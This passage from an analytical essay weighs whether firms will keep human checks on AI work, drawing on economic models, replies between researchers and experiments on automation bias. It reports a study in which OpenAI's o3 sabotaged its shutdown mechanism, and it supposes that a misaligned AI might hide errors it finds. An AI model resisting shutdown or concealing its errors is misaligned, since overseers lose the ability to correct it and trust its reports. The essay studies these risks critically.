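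Narayanan and Kapoor accept the bottleneck argument for systems in which a person must approve every action. They say the person usually ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. But they regard this as an extreme form of control, and they list many others. A firm can audit a system before and during use, or monitor it and call in a person when something looks unusual. It can give the system access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically if it crosses a safety limit. The software company, for example, could send each update to 1% of its customers first and withdraw it if their computers began to crash. No engineer would have to read the update, and an ordinary error would do much less damage, though an error that stayed hidden for a month would still reach everyone.

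They also expect people's jobs to consist more of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will do every task people can specify precisely, and that people will keep the rest because of "unknown unknowns".

They also accept that races between firms to cut safety are extremely common, and give examples from American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. In their account, these races happened because companies could make others bear the costs of poor safety, and each race ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs themselves. Being able to shift costs onto others is the condition about external harm in the two-firm game.

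Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of competition rewarding care is the self-driving industry. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Social media turned out differently. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and particular harms were hard to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

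The contrast is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was also aggressive and had not clearly suffered for it when the paper was written. Regulators could also revoke licences. The example therefore shows that care can benefit a company when crashes are visible and someone can punish the company for them, but not that it does so in an ordinary market.

### Replies to the normal-technology view

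*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It expects AI developers, governments and militaries to matter most, and notes that the developers are skilled at using AI and face little regulation.

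The figure for doctors shows that AI can spread quickly, but not that doctors have stopped checking its work. One member of the group, himself a doctor, describes colleagues who use AI to check their own work, typing in a treatment plan and asking whether it has any problems. The group's point about aggressive adopters is stronger when applied to the two-firm game, because one firm that stops checking is enough to put pressure on the others.

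Better AI also weakens the claim that market forces will keep it under control, because a firm gains less from supervising a system that rarely makes mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on systems being unreliable, so it is strongest before AI becomes better than its reviewers.

They might answer that this will rarely happen. They predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and they say that in chess a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. But mathematics has changed quickly since they wrote, and AI can now solve major open problems in that field. They have a stronger argument about consistency. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that both helped write a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent with an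 excellent average score may still be too erratic for a firm to leave unsupervised.

The two groups also disagree about how long existing methods of control will keep working. The AI Futures Project considers them valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts they could control a much more capable system that was working against its users. It expects AI to reach that level by improving itself, within two to ten years of its reply. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explains why he isn't very worried about AI that improves itself. If a discontinuity did occur, the slow adoption of sepsis tools would be a poor guide to what followed.

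### Would buyers pay for checked work?

The premium in the two-firm game depends on how much a check is worth to the buyer. When the AI gets 1% of updates wrong, the engineer's checks spare customers four errors in every 1,000 updates. A hospital that loses $10,000 from each error should be willing to pay up to $40 per update for the check, which is more than the $20 it costs. A small shop that loses $1,000 from each error should pay no more than $4. Checked work could therefore survive as a service for customers with a lot to lose, while most others would buy the unchecked version.

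If the AI improves until only 0.1% of updates contain an error, the check is worth just $4 to the hospital as well. A careful, well-informed buyer then stops paying for checks for the same reason a firm stops doing them.

Buyers also need some way to know that the check took place. People often pay for checks they could not do themselves, but a surveyor hired by a house buyer works for that buyer, whereas a firm that says it has reviewed its own AI's work is asking the buyer to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that consumers find product safety hard to assess, and they suggest labels and certification as remedies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that Ford's president in the Pinto years liked to say, "Safety doesn't sell". That might be true because buyers don't value safety, or because they can't see it when choosing a car.

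AI products can be at least as hard to judge from outside. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with colleagues in their newsletter, pointed out that Google had not released the full instructions, the code or the records of the run, or clearly defined what counted as human intervention. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much people had corrected, or whether the operating system was any good. If customers face the same problem with ordinary software, a firm that checks carefully will struggle to charge more for doing so.

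The self-driving companies' experience is only indirect evidence of demand, because regulators as well as passengers influenced which firms succeeded. A more direct test would be to offer customers the same AI work with and without an independently confirmed human check, and measure how much more they paid for the checked version. Asking them whether they value human review would reveal less, because they can say yes without paying for it.

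Even a buyer who could see what had been checked would pay only for protection against their own losses. If the one-in-a-million error that does $10 billion of damage would cost a customer $10,000, that customer should pay less than half a cent per update for a check worth $4,000 to society. A firm would therefore need another reason to keep checking, such as liability for the damage or an insurer that requires it.

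## What does the main economic model show?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini and colleagues extend the argument from a few competing firms to a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. The paper claims that growing computing power keeps making AI work cheaper, while checking stays expensive because it depends on human experience, so firms use more and more AI work that nobody has verified.

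### Two costs and four zones

The model ranks every task in the economy by how hard it is to automate, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If *i* is a task's difficulty and *K* is the available computing power, having AI do the task costs *i*/*K*. Firms give the task to AI when this is less than the wage they would pay a person.

The cost of checking is the wage multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the reviewer's experience. The feedback delay is the time before anyone finds out whether the work was good. Some programming mistakes show up within milliseconds, but an investment in a new company can take ten years to succeed or fail. Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. A firm can afford the check if the cost is below the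 firm's verification budget, which is the most it will pay.

To see how this sorts tasks, measure costs in days' wages. Suppose computing power is 0.5, reviewers have 10 years of experience, and the budget is half a day's wage. These numbers are illustrative, like all the inputs below:

| Task | Difficulty | Cost to automate | Feedback delay | Cost to check | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small program with good tests | 0.2 | 0.4 | Minutes | Almost 0 | Safe industrial |
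| Ten-year business plan | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 years | 1 | Runaway risk |
| Haircut | 0.8 | 1.6 | Minutes | Almost 0 | Artisan |
| Investment in a new company | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 years | 1 | Pure tacit |

The firm lets AI write the program and checks the result. It also lets AI write the business plan, because that costs less than a day's wage. Checking the plan would cost twice the budget, so the firm uses it unchecked. People still cut hair and choose investments.

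If computing power doubles, AI becomes cheaper than a person for all four tasks. The haircut moves into the safe zone because the customer can check it in a mirror. The investment moves into the runaway risk zone, where the business plan already was, because more computing power doesn't shorten the ten-year wait.

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks across the economy that AI can do cost-effectively, minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 70 out of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 30, the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If 28 tasks are in both groups, AI does 42 tasks that nobody can afford to check, and the *verifiable share* of its work is 28 out of 70, or 0.4.

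The gap can be a poor guide to the amount of unchecked work. If AI could do 50 tasks and people could afford to check 60, the gap would be negative. But if only 20 of those 60 were tasks AI could do, AI would still be doing 30 tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap because it matches the unchecked share once AI can do everything.

### Where future checkers come from

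People become good at checking work partly by doing it themselves. A junior loan officer learns which odd details matter by handling hundreds of applications. If AI handles them instead, she never gets that practice, and the bank later has fewer people who can check the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on work that AI could learn to do, plus any time they spend on simulated practice, and a fixed share of that experience fades each year. If people spend half their time on such work and 5% of experience fades annually, experience settles at 0.5/0.05 = 10 years. If AI takes over enough work to cut that time to 30%, experience falls towards 6 years.

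Suppose a bad loan takes four years to go wrong. If the checker has 10 years of experience, checking an AI's loan decision costs 0.4 days' wages, which is within the budget of 0.5. Once experience drops below 8 years, the check exceeds the budget and loans enter the runaway risk zone. With these numbers, that drop takes about 14 years, or about 4.5 years if AI takes over all such work at once.

However, automation also frees the time people need to practice. If they spent that 0.2 of their time in a good simulator, their experience would stay at 10. But somebody has to pay for practice that produces nothing to sell, whereas the bank used to get practice as a by-product of processing loans. Catalini and colleagues add that simulators can bring people only up to the limits of current knowledge, because AI could learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

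The equation also assumes that people gain no experience from reviewing AI decisions, however many they review. If reviewing taught as much as doing the work, moving 0.2 of people's time from one to the other would leave their experience unchanged. Reviewing probably teaches something, but less than doing the work, and the size of the problem depends heavily on how much it teaches.

As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This fits the first step of the feedback, but the research doesn't measure whether those workers' firms later became worse at checking.

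The other feedback affects people who are already experts. Suppose an AI keeps rejecting loans to ski schools because they earn nothing in summer, and a senior officer keeps correcting it. The bank can use her corrections as training data, and eventually the AI handles seasonal businesses without her. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, because the bank can buy them from someone else.

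This feedback could make unchecked work safer as well as more common, since the AI now judges ski schools correctly. A fuller version of the equations has a term for expert data improving the AI's behaviour. The simplified core model includes the missing junior loop but drops this term. It also leaves out the codifier's curse, a proposed addition, to keep the mathematics manageable.

### How alignment changes

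The model describes alignment, the extent to which AI does what people want, with a number *τ* between 0 and 1. Human oversight raises it and the measurability gap lowers it. If *T* is the share of people's time spent on steering and checking AI, and *η* is how strongly the gap causes drift, then

change in *τ* = (1 − *τ*)·*T* − *τ*·*η*·gap

Oversight repairs part of whatever alignment is missing, and drift removes part of whatever remains. The two balance when

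*τ* = *T* / (*T* + *η*·gap)

With *η* = 1 and a gap of 0.4, spending a tenth of people's time on oversight gives an alignment of 0.1/0.5 = 0.20, and spending half gives 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With no oversight, alignment decays towards zero.

These results depend on *η*, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, a tenth of people's time would be enough to hold alignment at about 0.71. If the gap were zero or negative, any amount of oversight would eventually produce perfect alignment, even in the earlier example where AI did 30 tasks unchecked.

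Catalini and colleagues assume this decay in alignment rather than deriving it from how AI systems learn. They support the assumption with experiments in which AI models pursued a goal in ways their users didn't want. In one, by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 7 in 100.

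Such experiments show that models can be misaligned, but not that they become more misaligned as the gap widens. Drift could come from training new models on unchecked work or from unnoticed changes in the world. Each cause would need its own equation, and the speed of drift could differ greatly between them.

### The hollow economy

The model measures the harm from unchecked work by multiplying the misaligned share by the unchecked share and the total amount of AI work:

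harm = (1 − *τ*)·(1 − *s*)·*L*

Suppose alignment *τ* is 0.9, the verifiable share of AI work *s* is 0.6, and the amount of AI work *L* is 100 units. Harm is then (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.6) × 100 = 4. If AI work grows to 1,000 units while alignment falls to 0.8 and the verifiable share falls to 0.4, harm is 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 120, which is 30 times as much. The increase in work accounts for a factor of ten, and the lower alignment and lower verifiable share together account for a factor of three.

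Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because bad work at first looks like good work. One of their examples is an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers, so they learn less. If enough work is like this, the economy becomes "hollow," with measured output rising while people get less of what they wanted, and the hidden failures eventually cause sudden losses.

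This result depends on the model counting only checked AI work as production. Unchecked work adds nothing if it is good and does harm if it is misaligned. In an example where each checked unit adds one unit of value and each unit of harm removes one, 1,000 units of AI work with a verifiable share of 0.4 produce 400 units of value. If alignment is 0.56, unchecked work does about 267 units of harm, so the economy still gains overall. If alignment is 0.20, harm rises to 480 units and the economy loses 80 units overall.

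But at an alignment of 0.20, the 600 unchecked units include 120 that did what people wanted. If these also counted as production, the loss of 80 would become a gain of 40. A correct invoice is worth the same to the customer whether or not anybody checked it, so there seems to be little reason to exclude it. An economy could still become hollow if the bad work did enough damage, but only under worse conditions than the model suggests.

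The formula also assumes that checking removes all the harm from the work people check. If reviewers caught only 40% of the misaligned work they saw, the harm in the second example would be 168 instead of 120. And because the formula only adds up harm, it does not distinguish a million slightly misleading reports from one failure that shuts down a country's power supply, so it cannot show whether unchecked work leads to catastrophe.

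Catalini and colleagues cite a small precedent, the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped drive buyers out of the US stock market within minutes. They also mention Zillow, which lost money buying houses at prices its algorithm had set too high, and the 2021 failure of the Texas power grid. These cases show that systems can look healthy until conditions change. But Zillow's losses fell largely on Zillow, which had every reason to check its prices, and the Texas failure had more to do with winter weather and a badly designed electricity market than with unchecked machine work.

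The model includes an adjustable term for how much society values the AI systems' own welfare. The resources that misaligned AI consumes count as waste if the term is zero, which treats the AI as a tool, and as a benefit if it is one, which treats the AI as humanity's successor. Economics can't determine which value is right, so even whether the welfare effect is positive or negative depends on a moral judgement from outside the model.

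### What the equations leave out

Catalini and colleagues prove their formal results in a few lines each, because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks because the model divides a task's difficulty by computing power. A larger verification budget makes more tasks affordable to check. If automation reduces practice and nothing replaces it, experience falls and checking becomes more expensive at a given wage. These results hold whenever the assumptions do. The sizes and speeds of the effects, and the hollow economy, are illustrations, because the paper estimates none of its quantities from data.

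Wages are one reason to doubt the missing junior loop's prediction that a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. The core model takes wages and verification budgets as given, but a later part of the paper lets wages rise faster than experience. If an expert has twice her colleague's experience and earns three times as much, each of her checks costs one and a half times as much under the checking formula. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper. A shortage of experts would presumably push their wages up, which might restore the original result, but the model doesn't determine wages, so it can't be used to determine which effect is stronger.

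The formula also leaves out the amount of work people have to check. It includes the delay before the outcome is known but not the hours spent checking, although MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) presents the model as a race in which biology fixes the time people need to check AI's work. The formula gives a three-page contract and a three-thousand-page contract the same checking cost if their faults would surface after the same delay. Nor does the verifiable share fall automatically when AI produces ten times as much, so the harm example has to assume the drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The core equations do not make human checking time the main limit on the economy, though the text repeatedly describes it that way.

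More importantly, the core model doesn't account for the possibility that reviewers make the work worse once AI outperforms them. Its formula for checking leaves out how often the AI errs, how many of those errors the reviewer catches, and how often she overturns correct work. In the model, an AI that errs once in ten tasks is therefore as worth checking as one that errs once in a million. Firms in the model leave work unchecked because checking is too expensive, but the engineer in the earlier software example would make the updates worse even if the review were free. Better tools for reviewers would solve a cost problem, but making a reviewer faster would not be enough if she is much less accurate than the AI.

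Huang and colleagues include more of this in their model of a single worker. She chooses how thoroughly to check, starting with obvious errors and moving on to steps that take more effort, such as repeating a calculation independently. When she finds an error, she has to redo the task herself. The AI's accuracy therefore affects her decision directly, as it did in the software example. Their model is much less informative about a whole economy, but it better explains why somebody might stop checking a good AI.

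Catalini and colleagues do sketch a similar effect in a later section, where a firm chooses its verification budget instead of taking it as given. Better alignment lowers the best budget, while more AI work raises it. If the misaligned share fell from 10% to 1% while the amount of AI work grew tenfold, the best budget would stay the same. They also give short formulas there for why firms check too little when others bear part of the harm, but leave the full formal treatment to an updated version of the paper.

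### Revisions and criticism

No such update appears to be public. MIT Sloan still called the work a working paper in June 2026, four months after it came out. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a California town hall that July, presents the same two cost curves and the missing junior loop without new estimates.

The published criticism is mostly informal. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 447*, called the paper fun and took its warning seriously, but asked whether it was "theory slop". He thought parts of it read like AI-generated text and the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument, though he added that there was no real way to know. The short proofs are sound even if AI wrote them, but Clark has a point that the theory adds little, because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusions.

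*Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with help from several AI models, takes up his complaint at greater length. It objects that the paper never cites Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In that theory, one badly done step can ruin the value of all the others. The blog post is not quite right to call this the paper's central mechanism, because the model adds up the checked AI work and counts the harm separately, so one bad piece of work doesn't destroy the rest. Kremer's theory might describe some catastrophes better than the model does.

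The blog post's objection about professional licences is stronger. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on work and can lose their careers if it is bad, so leaving it unchecked may not be in their interest. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect firms to keep paying experts in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failure is expensive. The objection is weaker for ordinary software. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray describes companies whose AI produces more code than people can realistically review, and says the code often ships anyway.

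*Theory Slop* also asks why AGI would still need human checkers, since a system that matched human judgement could presumably check its own work. This would be a serious problem for the economic model if checking required only ability, but a misaligned system might be able to find its own errors and not report them. Using a different AI as the checker partly avoids this problem, though Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems may share blind spots.

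In an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini addresses whether the model describes much beyond software. He says software comes first because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, and that the same forces will affect legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage. This explains why AI automates software early. But under the model's formula, fast feedback also makes software easy to check, so the worst problems should appear in fields with slower feedback, such as corporate strategy.

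In the same interview, Catalini stands by the paper's prediction that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, although nothing in the equations sets a date. He says that the full effects of current AI have yet to appear, partly because checking is the final bottleneck for many tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that firms use AI anyway, without checking its work. If firms wait until they can check, AI spreads more slowly and unchecked work stays rare. The model assumes instead that firms give AI any task it can do for less than the wage, whether or not anyone can afford to check the result.

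## Do people still catch the errors of a system that is better than they are?

The earlier software example assumed how many errors the engineer catches and how many good updates she spoils. Experiments suggest that people working with an AI usually do better than people without one, but that when the AI is better than the person, the pair usually does worse than the AI alone.

### From control rooms to language models

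In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where machines did the routine work and people watched for faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automation turns workers into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the machine fails. For example, an operator who no longer adjusts a boiler by hand has to take over just when it is malfunctioning.

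*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly describe people who could overrule the AI.

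One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was 73% accurate at both. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

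Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

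### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the best trials are in medicine. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, which raised the median score by only two percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, used a system that set out where the clinician and the AI disagreed and commented on each view. This system helped clinicians more, but the AI alone still had the highest average.

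| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

In the trial with 70 clinicians, the gap between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the clinicians added nothing to the AI's average accuracy, whereas the people judging hotel reviews reduced it.

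A larger trial, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), helps explain how doctors fall behind. 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for real cases that other doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored lower than leading models alone. They added some good recommendations that the AI had missed, but they often left out good ones it had given them, which hurt their plans more than their additions helped. If they had included the AI's good recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' plans and the AI's.

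In these trials, the AI advised doctors who were doing the task themselves. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes closer to testing how well people check an AI's work. A version of Google's medical system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and wrote up notes with a diagnosis. Experienced doctors then edited the notes without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them, and other doctors rated the diagnoses before and after the edits. The edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four scenarios and made it worse in 13. When the notes came from less experienced doctors, whose diagnoses were weaker than the AI's, the edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the 60. The reviewers also edited for other reasons, such as shortening the AI's long notes, and their edits had less effect on its treatment plans.

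A reviewer's contribution can disappear quickly as models improve. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of health questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models outscored doctors without this editing. GPT-4.1 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, but it may still have favoured answers written in its own style.

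Doctors do still add something in other settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. When a cardiologist oversaw the AI, the final assessments had fewer errors, and the specialists judging them preferred them. The 6.5% includes only the fabrications the cardiologists noticed, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

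Reviewers can also have information that is unavailable to the AI. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and the doctors contributed mainly by adapting them to local practice and to what their patients expected. An AI could outperform doctors and still lack a particular hospital's instructions for the morning of surgery. When doctors told the AI what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they put in less effort but introduced errors.

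### Chess

Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computers, largely because the amateurs were good at choosing which program's advice to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess programs have since become so strong that a person can hardly do better than defer to one. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days before each move, nearly all top games now end in draws. This is consistent with skilled people no longer adding much, although near-perfect play by both sides would also produce draws.

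Chess programs have one clear goal and a board that shows everything relevant. A cardiologist may know something about the patient that isn't in the file, so her contribution could last longer than the chess player's.

### Code and AI agents

The software engineer in the earlier example caught 40% of the errors made by the better AI. Dissanayake and colleagues found nearly the same rate in a laboratory. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

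Participants also usually didn't realize when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and about six on tasks where they didn't. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

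A firm should probably expect a lower catch rate than this. Two thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than an engineer whose AI is right 99 times in 100.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three laboratory experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents caught many of the others themselves. They often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A person who catches few errors can therefore still be valuable if some of them are errors that nobody else would have found.

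A firm that sends people only the cases an AI is unsure about also needs them to be good at those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 where it needed correcting.

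### When the answer key is wrong

All these results depend on somebody knowing the right answer, which is harder when the AI is better than the people who write the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by experts. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several errors. When the researchers looked more closely and checked with the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to all those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

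Errors in the answer key can reverse the result of a study on human review. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the key is wrong on 40 others. Graded against this key, the AI will appear to have made 50 errors, although 40 of those answers are correct. A reviewer who has the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key will replace those 40 correct answers with wrong ones and get credit for it. The study will report that she caught at least 80% of the AI's errors, even though she may have caught none of the 10 real ones.

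The physicists could settle their disputes because each problem had a definite answer, and experts could recognise a mistake once a disagreement drew attention to it. But the second look depended on that disagreement, so if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answer would have counted as correct. Mistakes are harder to establish in medical studies, which often use other doctors' opinions as the answer key. In the AMIE study, for example, raters could have given a low rating to a diagnosis that was right for reasons they didn't understand.

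### Why people miss errors

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

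People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them, although the researchers had told them the proportion. Students missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more than a single student did, because the vote fails when most of the voters are wrong. These students weren't checking an AI, but a reviewer of very accurate work also has few errors to find.

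Trust also returns quickly after a failure. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second group included just six people, so the exact figures are uncertain. If one correct result makes reviewers less careful, a long run of them will probably have a stronger effect. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's trust at all.

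Fatigue and fluent writing probably contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker. According to the Polish science news site Kopalnia Wiedzy, Mitchell and colleagues say that tired users with too much to read look for shortcuts and take polished language or a list of sources as a sign that the work is good. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

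### Losing the skill

Bainbridge worried that supervisors would lose the skills they need. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights such growths. Doctors working without the AI found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

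The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths unaided, not how well they checked the AI. But a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably notice fewer of those that the AI overlooks. The fall appeared within about three months, while the doctors were still doing nearly half of their procedures without AI. If AI caused the fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

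For other kinds of work, the evidence is mostly self-reported. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said her coding skills were getting rusty because she generated everything with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled results don't show how working with AI affects skills over the longer term. Experiments that last an afternoon may therefore overstate how well people will review AI work after relying on it for several years.

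### What helps reviewers

A common suggestion is that people should reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it. In the trial with 70 clinicians, judging first did not raise average accuracy. Clinicians who judged first averaged 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, a difference that could be chance. Judging first might still help when the AI is wrong, which an average can hide. It also takes away much of the time the AI saves, because the person has to do the task as well.

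Asking for reasons is a lighter version of the same idea. Mitchell and colleagues propose that users state their reasons before giving approval, and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators justify important decisions in their own words. Neither proposal comes with test results. A better display alone is not enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

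There is better evidence for planting errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on an app where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labeled each of those correctly. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images that needed labels too, but they raised more false alarms.

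That trade-off could waste a lot of good work when the AI rarely makes mistakes. Suppose planted errors made the engineer in the software example reject 5% of the better AI's good updates instead of 2%. In every 1,000 updates, she could catch at most six more errors but would throw out about 30 more good updates, unless each rejection led only to a second look.

The researchers also used the known images to correct people's answers afterwards. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers measured how far off those probabilities typically were on the known images. With groups of nine people and 20% cancerous cells throughout, yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while corrected probabilities missed about 9% and gave false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. This improvement required nine people per image and a supply of images with known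 answers.

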